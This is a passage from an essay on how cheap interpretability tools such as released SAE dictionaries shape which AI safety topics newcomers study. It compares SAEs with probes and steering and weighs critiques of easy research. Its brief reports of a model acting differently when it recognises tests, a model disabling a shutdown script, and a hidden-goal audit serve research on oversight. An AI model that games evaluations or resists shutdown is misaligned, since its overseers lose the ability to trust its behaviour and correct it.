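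Biologists need more than a gene's sequence to experiment on it. Isserlin and colleagues explain that researchers can test thousands of genes at once to see which are relevant, but to study a particular one further they need a purified protein, a good antibody or a probe. If these don't exist, researchers have to make them, which is slow and may fail, so most choose a gene whose tools already exist.

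Later work supports this account. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024), neglected genes often turn up in large experiments, but researchers drop them when they summarise and write up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) found that early in the pandemic, researchers likewise ignored genes that genome-wide data had linked to COVID-19 unless scientists had already studied them for other reasons.

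So a general tool seems to widen research only when the other things an experiment needs are also easy to get throughout the field. A scientist with a satellite image could start studying a place almost immediately, while one with a gene's sequence might need another year of work. AI methods are general, but they need data, and some subjects have far more of it than others.

The mice are an exception, since cheaper access to particular animals led to more varied research. This may be because the studies measured different things. Aghion and colleagues looked at the variety of research that used the mice, while Isserlin and colleagues looked at how biologists divided their attention among all the receptors. A good probe could lead biologists to ask new questions about one receptor while drawing them away from others. That would count as widening in the first kind of study and narrowing in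 the second.

The three favourable studies are good evidence that cheap tools attract people and that those people do varied work. They are much weaker evidence about whether this took work away from other topics, because none of them appears to measure what the newcomers would otherwise have worked on.

### Where do open models and dictionaries fit?

Libraries such as TransformerLens are the closest match to cheaper satellite images. They work on many models and don't favour particular concepts, so we expect them to widen the range of questions people ask about model internals. But they do very little for someone who wants to study debate or prove a theorem.

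An open-weight model is more like an engineered mouse, because it is a single object that people can use for many kinds of experiments. A popular model should therefore lead to varied research on that model, and perhaps to less research on others.

Released feature dictionaries are the closest match to chemical probes. Each one works on a particular model, and somebody else has already paid for the most expensive step. If research on features follows the same pattern as research on receptors, it will concentrate on the models with good public dictionaries, and few researchers will use a dictionary that is hard to obtain or works badly.

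Within one model, however, a dictionary is more like a satellite. It covers thousands of concepts at once but has gaps, as satellite images do where there is cloud. A student who starts from a dictionary with no good entry for refusal is less likely to study refusal. Feature browsers could narrow the search further, because students who search Neuronpedia for "deception" in the same model will see much the same features first.

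The receptors are a weak comparison for AI safety as a whole, even though they look like the better one because nearly all of these tools cover one branch of the field. The new receptors were close substitutes, so a biologist who could study one could probably study another. Interpretability, scalable oversight and theory require different skills and appeal to different people. A dictionary might therefore strongly affect which model an interpretability researcher studies but have little effect on whether someone chooses interpretability over oversight.

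The rewards for copying may differ too. In the gem experiment, people stopped exploring because they could share fully in somebody else's discovery. Newcomers to AI safety compete for a limited number of places, which should push some of them towards less popular topics. But a selector who mainly looks for technical skill may give the tenth steering project almost as much credit as the first, in which case copying remains attractive.

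The receptor rankings also took about 15 years to develop, whereas Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 less than a year ago. A dictionary loses much of its value when researchers switch to a newer model, while a biologist can use the same probe for decades.

Finally, biologists can compare the attention a gene gets with evidence of its importance that doesn't depend on how many people study it, such as genome-wide searches for links to disease. Stoeger and colleagues made this comparison and found that the most studied genes received more attention than their importance seemed to justify. Nobody can do the same for AI safety topics, because the field has no equivalent measure of their importance.

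## Did the topics that became cheap turn out to be promising?

Even without a measure of a topic's importance, researchers can test whether a method does something useful better than the alternatives. They have tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) especially thoroughly, often against steering vectors and probes, which needed few resources even before the free tools existed.

### What did researchers hope SAEs would do?

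Researchers had high hopes for SAEs in 2023 and 2024. In a 2025 exchange with Sam Marks of Anthropic, Nanda recalled that they wanted SAEs to reveal things in a model that nobody had thought to look for, to give each concept a crisp representation, and ideally to break the activations down completely into concepts people can understand.

In the happiness example, the appeal was that a good dictionary would have separate entries for happiness and exclamation marks, so a researcher could use the happiness entry without also picking up exclamation marks.

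According to Marks, many people saw SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on interpretability being exhaustive and accurate. A developer with a complete list of a model's features could check it for dangerous ones. Finding none would be reassuring, but much less so if the list left out an unknown share of the features.

### How did SAEs compare with simpler methods?

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the steering test, each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its response to an ordinary instruction. A language model then gave the response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

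$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A response with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A response that talks about the bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero. The detection test measured how well each method distinguished text that expressed a concept from text that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

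| Method | What it uses | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 72 examples of the concept | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 144 labelled examples | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | A released dictionary and its labels | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature picked using examples | The dictionary and 144 labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
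| Linear probe | 144 labelled examples | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | 144 labelled examples | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means, the method behind the happiness vector, beat SAEs on both tests. A language model wrote the examples for less than $0.00006 each, so the data for one concept cost less than a cent. Counting words nearly matched the best SAE result at detection, which suggests that many of the concepts could be recognised from vocabulary alone.

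Kantamneni and Engels (2025) looked for conditions in which SAEs should help. A probe has thousands of numbers to choose from, so with few examples or some wrong labels, it can easily learn a pattern that appears in the data only by chance. Restricting it to a few meaningful features might prevent that. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they had wanted SAEs to win, but promising early results kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

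In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test closer to a practical safety problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including some disguised with jailbreaks. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors hadn't seen. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

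An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts.

The team had expected the opposite, because a probe restricted to a few clean concepts should have less opportunity to learn a misleading cue, such as exclamation marks instead of happiness. But if the dictionary's entries for happiness and exclamation marks predict the training labels equally well, nothing makes the probe choose the right one. The dictionary also lost relevant information. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the activations themselves.

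Marks objected that this experiment doesn't really test whether an SAE has found the right concepts, because even with a perfect dictionary, a probe limited to a few features might generalise no better than an ordinary one. He would have preferred a test in which people inspect the features and remove the irrelevant ones. Nanda answered that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so if probes can do it and SAEs can't, that still counts against SAEs. Marks seems right that the result is weak evidence about how accurately SAEs describe a model, but Nanda's point matters more to someone choosing a method for building a monitor.

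Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority because of their own experiment and other evidence. Other groups had found SAEs disappointing for steering, for other kinds of probing and for removing knowledge from models, and most successes shown in fair comparisons involved narrow or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, though they expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations.

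### How much did the released dictionaries affect the results?

AxBench used the Gemma models partly because dictionaries for them already existed, so Wu and colleagues didn't have to train their own. They published less than six months after the release of those dictionaries, Gemma Scope. The free dictionaries made SAE research easier, including research showing where SAEs failed.

But researchers who test a released dictionary can mistake a fault in that dictionary for a fault in the method. Google DeepMind had trained Gemma Scope's chat dictionaries on activations from the chat model as it processed ordinary text formatted to look like user messages, rather than conversations. Smith and colleagues suspected that this was hurting their results and trained the dictionaries further on real chats, which closed about half the gap between SAEs and linear probes. An outside researcher might have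 blamed the whole gap on SAEs, but Smith and colleagues had built the dictionaries themselves, so they knew where to look for the fault and had the resources to fix it.

Poor labels can also contribute to weak results. AxBench took its concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these often describe particular words and miss more abstract patterns. When they ignored the labels and picked the feature that best matched their examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve at all.

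In their May rebuttal on steering, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled Gemma Scope features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. They looked for features that were active on most posts with a certain tag, such as "baseball", and on few others. They then filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They scored around 0.6 on the larger model, compared with less than 0.2 for SAEs in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

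The two studies addressed different questions. AxBench started from a list of concepts and tested the corresponding features, which is roughly like searching Neuronpedia for "happiness" and using the first result. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for features that matched a tag well, so their results show that a dictionary contains some good steering features, not that it has one for every concept a user might want. Their concepts were also simpler, and prompting scored higher on them too.

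Jørgensen and Hansen's method only considers tags with at least 50 posts. Somebody with 50 labelled posts about baseball could compute a difference in means directly, without an SAE. Better labels may therefore make SAE steering useful only when the user already has enough labelled data to do without it. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting is hard to match for practical use and see more value in SAEs for research, where steering can confirm that a feature's label is right.

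The rebuttal also needed little compute. Most runs took less than a day on one server, and some used a gaming graphics card. Outsiders have more trouble correcting for a dictionary's size, because a larger dictionary picks up concepts that a smaller one misses but takes much more compute to train. So if a concept is missing from a released dictionary, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

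### Why did the early measurements look better?

While researchers were developing SAEs, they mostly measured how accurately a dictionary reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features. They could calculate this as soon as training ended, which made the feedback loop very short. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this measure on artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data, so an SAE can apparently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

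Google DeepMind's team came to regret relying on this measure. Its December 2025 paper, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, says that in the six months after Anthropic's influential 2023 paper, the team learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. It attributes this to "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when the team improved reconstruction, which gave quick feedback, but didn't test SAEs on tasks.

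Scores for automatic explanations have a similar problem. To score a feature's description, researchers give a language model the description and passages with some words highlighted, and the model uses the description to classify the highlighting as correct or incorrect.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on untrained versions with random weights. In the larger models, the features from both got similar scores. As a control, they gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores for that version fell almost to the level of guessing.

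A random network still turns every occurrence of "happy" into similar numbers, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to that word. "The word happy" is then an accurate description of the feature, but it describes the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues found that features from trained models respond to a wider range of words in later layers, while those from random models usually respond to only one or a few. The trained models therefore do contain something extra, which the usual score largely doesn't measure.

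A feature browser shows a newcomer a description of a feature and some passages that fit it, which is much the same evidence the scoring model is given. That evidence can't show whether the model being studied uses the feature for anything.

### What have SAEs helped people discover?

SAEs have done better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Smith and colleagues had one such success during their own negative experiment, when they noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions, so a detector could have scored well using punctuation. They fixed the data, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAE.

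They doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and Engels found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

In another case, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso were using SAEs to study why models invent facts. They came across features that were active when the model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about, and others that were active when it didn't. Nobody had given the SAE examples of known and unknown names. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer where it would have admitted ignorance, or say it didn't know the answer to an easy question. This shows that the features influenced the model's behaviour, which a good description of them would not show on its own.

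Anthropic's 2025 exercise tested discovery in a setting closer to a safety audit. Researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Unlike a real audit, the exercise had a known right answer, so the researchers could check whether an explanation was correct or merely plausible. Google DeepMind counts extracting the hidden goal among the things SAEs have proved useful for.

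The exercise had a weakness, though. The searchers could look through a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents came from the training that gave the model its goal, and those documents were obviously suspicious. Semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good alternative to SAEs. Marks, who worked on the exercise, concluded that understanding training data without looking inside the model is easier than he had thought. A real developer might not have such documents to find, because a model could acquire an unwanted goal from training data that looks normal. It isn't clear whether SAEs would work in that case either.

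Nanda and his colleagues concluded from results like these that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering things nobody has thought of, but that a researcher who already knows what to study usually does better to collect examples of it and train a probe or compute a vector. Someone studying happiness, for example, can write cheerful and gloomy sentences. Someone who wonders why a model gives strange answers to medical questions doesn't know which sentences to write, and might start with an SAE.

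Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovery. He sees more value in using it when people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For instance, a model might tell people what it believes or what it expects them to believe. The two would often match, so correct answers alone wouldn't show which one the model was reporting.

Marks and colleagues had tested a simple version of this idea on a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They used SAE features to remove its reliance on gender without gender-labelled data. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks still thinks the argument holds for harder cases that can't be solved by deleting a few words.

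### When is steering worth using?

Steering has done poorly as a general way to control a model. In AxBench, prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while difference-in-means steering stayed at about 0.24. Two models are too few to establish that steering generally gains less than prompting from a larger model.

Stronger steering also made the model worse at following instructions, for every method Wu and colleagues tested. In earlier layers, steering too strongly eventually made the concept itself appear less often. Difference in means scored nearly twice as high in the earlier layers tested as in the later ones. A newcomer who gets one cheerful paragraph from a happiness vector has therefore seen very little of how the vector behaves. A direction that Wu and colleagues trained specifically for steering averaged 0.543, much closer to fine-tuning's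 score, so the weak results partly reflect how people usually compute the vectors.

Prompting has an advantage on AxBench because developers train chat models to follow instructions and the task is easy to put into words. Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 involved something harder to put into words. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

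Anthropic's researchers computed a vector for the model's awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the activations. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Telling the model "this is not a test" would probably have made it more suspicious, and realistic test data is hard to produce, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model. Google DeepMind's team could not think of a method they expected to work better than steering here.

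The 8% figure needs some care because the vector could also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it misbehave, so an auditor has to work out which vectors actually changed what the model believed.

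The vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not work better. It was calculated in almost the same way as the happiness vector. But the researchers also needed two things that free tools don't provide: access to the internals of an unreleased model, and the judgement to tell a real change in behaviour from a side effect.

Probes have perhaps the best record of the three methods. After their harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues recommended linear probes for monitoring leading models for unsafe behaviour because they need little computing power. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Probes are less useful for steering, where they scored 0.098 on AxBench. The biggest savings in computing power were therefore for SAEs, but the methods that did best on known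 targets had always needed little of it.

### What is pragmatic interpretability?

Google DeepMind's team went further in December 2025, giving up its aim of reverse-engineering neural networks almost completely in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Under this approach, a researcher starts with a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, which may not involve looking inside the model. The task could be finding a hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour.

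In one investigation, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

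The team also advises against relying on GPT-2 Small and similar models, which rules out many of the easiest first projects. But it still wants quick feedback, and aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working. It now wants that feedback from a useful task instead of from reconstruction error.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. He suspects that much of the field has stopped trying to understand intelligence well enough to solve the underlying problem. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that methods such as monitoring a model's written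 reasoning could prevent a catastrophe without a deep theory.

The team had anticipated part of Ngo's objection. Its members agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they disagree about how many. But the team thinks curiosity-driven work is already over-represented because so many researchers enjoy it, so the next person should probably do something more practical. This could be true even if Ngo is right that the greatest discoveries come from open-ended research. Settling the question would require knowing how likely one more curiosity-driven researcher is to make such a discovery, and neither side offers an estimate.

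Work on SAEs did not stop. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month, nine months after its team had lowered the priority of SAE research. The company evidently still thought the tools were worth providing, but the release also shows that a topic can keep getting easier to study after the toolmakers have come to expect less of it. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six current approaches, and they think it is still unclear whether today's methods can deal with the most serious ways a model could fail.

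### What could a newcomer have known at the time?

It would be unfair to judge a researcher's choice in early 2024 by experiments that came out in 2025. Anthropic's 2023 results were striking, and nobody had yet shown that SAEs did worse than simpler methods on a broad set of tasks. Anthropic had also compared a trained model with a random one and found that their explanation scores differed. Those models had a single layer, and Heap and colleagues later found that the difference shrinks in larger models.

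A promising bet can also turn out badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SAEs had a probability $p$ of providing a nearly complete account of a model, which would make a newcomer's work worth 100 units of safety. Otherwise they would be a handy tool for discovery, and the work would be worth 2. The newcomer's best alternative is worth 5. SAEs are the better choice if

$$100p + 2(1-p) > 5 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p > 3.1\%$$

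A researcher who put the chance at 10% in early 2024 would have expected 11.8 units from SAEs and been right to choose them, even though they would probably have been disappointed. If the results of 2025 lowered their estimate to 1%, the expected value would fall to about 3, and a newcomer with the same alternative should choose it over SAEs. Smith and colleagues similarly say that the field's large investment in SAEs made most sense while they might still have transformed interpretability.

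Some of the negative results could have come sooner. Anyone with an SAE in 2024 could have quickly compared it with a difference in means or a linear probe on a task they cared about. Most early work instead tried to improve SAEs on metrics designed for SAEs, so a newcomer who read the latest papers would have seen steady improvement.

Newcomers in late 2026 face a similar choice over natural language autoencoders and the J-lens. Because both methods produce words, their output is even easier to read than a list of features, and probably easier to believe. Researchers don't yet seem to have tested either method in a comparison as broad as AxBench. The J-lens did not beat an older method on GPT-2, though that may mean little for larger models. A student who tries either method this year can start with the checks that researchers were slow to apply to SAEs, by running it on a model with random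 weights and testing whether a prompt or a probe does the same job.

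## Is it a mistake to work where experiments are easy?

Suppose a newcomer spends three months studying the features of Gemma 2 2B. They use a released dictionary, compare their results with those from a prompt and a probe, and publish a careful write-up. Whether this was a mistake depends partly on whether findings about a small model carry over to more dangerous ones, and partly on what else they could have done with the time.

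### The streetlight charge

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, made a forceful case against easy research in December 2024. His post *The Field of AI Alignment* is about alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His argument has four steps:

1. Most alignment researchers work on problems that are easy, and not on the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives.
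2. Progress is easy to see and its importance isn't, so people who make visible progress stay in the field and others leave.
3. Newcomers who glimpse a hard problem see no way to start on it, and turn to something easier.
4. Solving the easier problems brings nobody closer to solving the hard ones.

Wentworth's conclusion depends on steps 1 and 4, but he mostly takes these as given and refers readers to earlier essays. The post contributes steps 2 and 3, which explain how a field could get into this state.

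He illustrates step 2 with two invented graduates. Alice works on getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that humans rely on. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, gets some toy results and keeps his funding.

This kind of selection can be strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 newcomers start on an easy topic, where 90% get a visible result from each grant, and 50 start on a hard one, where 20% do. If only people with results continue, 45 remain on the easy topic after one grant and 10 on the hard one. After a second grant, about 95% of those left work on the easy topic. In the two-topic model, newcomers crowded into a topic because they wanted a quick result. Selection would produce the same pattern even if nobody considered ease when choosing.

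Wentworth grants that the easy problems might still be the right ones, but selection would favour them even if they weren't. So the newcomer can't treat interpretability's popularity, or their own sense of progress, as evidence that their work matters.

Bob's topic is debate, which has much weaker tools than interpretability. Wentworth uses "easy" to mean that a person can produce something, whether or not good software exists for it. His complaint would therefore apply to much of the field even if nobody had written TransformerLens.

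Switching to a hard problem isn't necessarily better for the newcomer either. Wentworth thinks progress on hard problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of someone with a physics doctorate, and that most students who enter the field lack these. If he is right, an ordinary newcomer who gave up working on Gemma 2 2B for a hard problem would probably end up like Alice. He proposes recruiting different people instead.

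Wentworth may not have had this newcomer in mind. In the comments on his post, he said that interpretability is quite different from the work he was criticising. He thought 90% of it was bad, but that the field didn't reward bad work too heavily. He also thought the field might be on track to handle the core problems if humanity had about ten times as long as he expects. Other researchers do accuse people in interpretability of searching under the streetlight, pointing to the field's well-defined projects and short feedback loops.

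### What is wrong with toy problems?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, criticised interpretability more directly in 2023. He objected that researchers kept studying small networks trained on simple tasks and rarely explained why they had picked those tasks. A person could usually guess how a network might perform such tasks. But people use neural networks for problems whose solutions nobody can write down, so Casper expected the failures of advanced systems to involve mechanisms that are much harder to guess.

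He also warned that finding a part of a network that performs a task is less impressive than it sounds. Other researchers had "trained" networks by deleting the parameters that didn't help with a task, and the remaining network could do it. So someone who looks for a circuit by deleting everything unhelpful may partly be building a small network that does the task, rather than finding out how the original network did it.

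Casper wanted exploratory work to continue without taking up most of the field's effort. He also thought anyone doing it should be able to explain how it might lead to a practical method.

His criticism came before the large dictionaries, and Gemma 2 2B is a general language model rather than one trained on a toy task. But the newcomer can still ask a toy question about it. Finding a direction for happiness adds little, because most people would guess that a language model represents happiness somehow. Studying why the model refuses a harmless medical question could reveal something that nobody would have guessed.

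Barez and colleagues warn that overinvesting in interpretability could leave AI systems less safe overall if other safeguards would have reduced the risk more. One of their examples is the cross-layer transcoder, a type of dictionary that spans several layers of a model. Training a set for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours. They say funders should estimate how much safety the money would buy elsewhere before making large investments of this kind.

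This applies less to the newcomer, who mostly spends their own time. It matters more to them that many interpretability researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer. Barez and colleagues call this assumption "largely untested" in their survey, so even if the newcomer correctly explains some behaviour of Gemma 2 2B, that may not make anyone safer.

### Can easy problems lead to hard ones?

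Wentworth expects people who avoid hard problems to say that they need a simplifying assumption, that solving an easier version is still useful progress, or that their work will help with near-term AIs, which can then solve the harder problems. He regards these as excuses. His critics answer that simplifying a problem and solving an easier version first are standard ways to approach anything difficult. A later review published with *The Field of AI Alignment* says that much of what that post condemns is "correct prioritization by tractability".

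Tractability is a good reason to choose an easier problem if solving that problem is valuable enough. If a newcomer could complete 1% of an easy problem or 0.01% of a hard one, the easy problem is the better choice as long as solving it is worth more than a hundredth as much as solving the hard one. Wentworth claims that solving many of the easy problems is worth approximately nothing, in which case their tractability doesn't matter. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much the easier problems contribute to the hard ones, and showing that the easier problems are more tractable can't settle that.

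Leo Gao, another AI researcher, pointed to the history of AI. Some language experts long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching unrelated to real intelligence, but small improvements to those networks produced today's models. Gao said that most AI papers contributed nothing to this progress, so a field can advance quickly even if most of its work is useless.

Wentworth replied that in alignment the bad work also gets the most attention. Gao didn't think this was unique to alignment, because for a long time the most popular AI papers weren't the important ones either. Many academics disliked GPT-2, for example.

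The history of AI is encouraging, but it is somewhat biased towards Gao's side, because people remember the small steps that led somewhere and forget the rest. Wentworth suggested telling the two kinds of step apart in advance by asking whether a piece of work would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and other things had changed.

By that standard, a list of labels for Gemma 2 2B's features is worth very little, because it will be obsolete when people stop using the model. A better way to check labels could work on later models too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly thinks that research on models very different from future ones is mostly useful for showing which methods work. On this view, the features for known and unknown names mattered more as evidence that SAEs can find things nobody was looking for than for what they revealed about invented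 facts.

### What does feedback protect against?

A researcher can also go wrong by working on a hard problem for years without learning that the approach is hopeless or that the problem was the wrong one. Theorists have published several lists of the hardest parts of alignment, and the lists differ. Someone who commits to one list without any way to test it takes a considerable risk.

Nanda gave 80,000 Hours a more general reason to want feedback, which is that most hypotheses are false and human intuition isn't good enough to pick out the true ones. This is a strong argument for experiments, but how much it favours quick ones depends on how well they separate true ideas from false.

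Suppose one idea in ten is true. A good test passes 90% of true ideas and 20% of false ones, so the probability that an idea which passes is true is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 33\%$$

A poor test passes 90% of true ideas and 80% of false ones. If an idea has a 10% chance of being true, passing this test raises that chance only to 11%. Passing ten such tests raises it only to about 27%, even if the tests are independent. The newcomer might learn more from one well-chosen comparison that takes two weeks than from ten afternoons of reading plausible feature descriptions.

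Even with good experiments on tiny networks, researchers can take years to reach the right answer. A 2023 paper that Nanda supervised explained how small networks learn a mathematical operation called group composition. In 2024 other researchers argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third group then found that both explanations had missed something. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he believes the third paper, but isn't entirely sure. The experiments were easy enough to run that other people could find the errors, which is an advantage over an argument that nobody can test. But a newcomer will probably have only three months, and may publish a first explanation before anyone has found what it missed.

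### Are today's models close enough to the dangerous ones?

In the early 2020s, a researcher who wanted to study how models deceive people, or how they behave differently when they recognise a test, had to rely largely on theory or artificial examples. Google DeepMind argues that this has changed because recent models show hints of scheming, awareness of being tested and other behaviour that matters for safety, which researchers can now study directly. Experiments that in 2021 seemed easy to run but far from the real problem might be much closer to it today.

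This reply supports experiments on recent, capable models but counts against experiments on very small ones. Google DeepMind's team holds projects on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because it is too easy to spend months studying a quirk that larger models don't share. It wants these projects to have a convincing link to a safety goal and an objective test of progress towards it. The team also prefers less explored settings, and thinks it is easier for a researcher to make a big difference by studying models that reason at length before answering than by working on SAEs.

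The team's example of a tiny model is GPT-2 Small. Gemma 2 2B is a reasonable model for studying refusal, but a poor one for studying how a model plans a long task or hides a goal. The newcomer also has less need to start small than in 2023, because they can now look up the features of much larger models on Neuronpedia. If they choose Gemma 2 2B only because the tutorial used it, this defence of easy experiments doesn't apply to them.

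A safety method that works on every model available today could still fail on systems smarter than humans. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike as saying that the field is still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans, and that nobody has yet seen how current methods handle it. This uncertainty applies to nearly all experimental safety research, including control and scalable oversight, so it gives a newcomer little reason to choose one experimental topic over another.

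### Who should choose something else?

Nanda's advice falls between the critics and the defenders. He told 80,000 Hours that he wants more talented people in every area of AI safety, including interpretability. But he expects interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed", so he thinks someone with no preference between areas should probably pick a more neglected one. He named control and model organisms as promising newer areas, and worried that too few people seemed excited about making AI systems safe in the first place, for example through scalable oversight or adversarial robustness.

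He also thinks people in AI safety pay too much attention to neglectedness because they assume a researcher could do equally good work on any topic. Moving someone from interpretability to control changes the size of each field by only one person, but it could turn an excellent interpretability researcher into a mediocre control researcher.

This is a good reason not to move established researchers around to even out the numbers. It justifies a newcomer's first choice less well, because newcomers don't yet know what they are good at. Nanda says that people judge their own fit badly, and he advises them to try more than one area and apply widely. A newcomer who spent three months on features would learn whether they like interpretability and are good at it, but not whether they would have been better at control. Spending just two weeks on a control project first would give them something to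 compare it with.

Some of the technical skills that Nanda thinks people gain from interpretability clearly carry over to other topics. People working on control tell him that being a good empirical scientist helps there too, and Google DeepMind says interpretability researchers are good at forming hypotheses about confusing behaviour and trying to disprove them. Knowing how to patch activations is less useful to someone who goes on to run debates between models, and hardly useful in theoretical work.

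The skills also carry over to jobs outside safety. Some critics suspect that interpretability attracts young researchers partly because it prepares them for well-paid work in ordinary machine learning. That may be a good reason for a newcomer to choose it, but the training doesn't help safety research if they leave the field.

### What would make the three months worthwhile?

The project would be a good choice if the newcomer asked a question whose answer could matter beyond Gemma 2 2B and had no much better option, such as a place with a good mentor in scalable oversight. For example, they might test whether a popular way of labelling features predicts what happens when someone changes those features, then repeat the test on a larger model. A negative result would be useful too, because it could keep other people from relying on the labels.

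A project that discovers nothing can still be harmless. Suppose the newcomer would otherwise have spent the time on a topic where they made no progress, or on work unrelated to safety. Then safety loses little or nothing. The skills might make up for the time even if the alternative was useful research. If the newcomer has five years to spend on AI safety and the first three months produce nothing, they need to be about 5% more productive in the remaining 57 months to break even:

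$$\frac{3}{57} \approx 5.3\%$$

That seems achievable for someone learning to do research for the first time. But the 5% has to be a gain over what they would have learned elsewhere, and a three-month control project would also have taught them a lot.

The newcomer is most likely to waste the time if they produce plausible labels that nobody checks or uses, while turning down a project that suited them equally well and mattered more. The loss grows if they stay because results keep coming. After two years of work like this, they would need to be 67% more productive in their remaining 36 months to break even, which is much harder to believe.

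To guard against this in exploratory research generally, Google DeepMind recommends that researchers set a time limit before they start, preferably review the work at the end with someone outside the project, and extend it at most once if they still have no objective test of what they found. A newcomer working alone could ask someone who works on control or scalable oversight to do the review, since another interpretability researcher may find the same features fascinating.

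## What happens when other safety experiments become cheap too?

If newcomers choose interpretability because it is easy to start, they should spread out once other topics get good tools. Interpretability would then lose some of its share of first projects, even if its own tools kept improving. If newcomers choose it mostly because they find the inside of a language model fascinating, better tools elsewhere should matter much less. Several other kinds of safety experiment have become far easier to start, most of them since 2025, so these explanations could already be tested, but hardly anyone seems to be recording which topics newcomers choose.

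### Which experiments have become cheaper?

Behavioural evaluations got a good general tool slightly before the rest. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect, a free toolkit for writing evaluations. A researcher specifies the tasks, how the model should attempt them and how to score the answers. Inspect then runs the test and logs what the model did. A companion library, Inspect Evals, offers ready-made evaluations. It held over 70 when *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) described it, and over 120 by May 2026, according to its *About the Register*.

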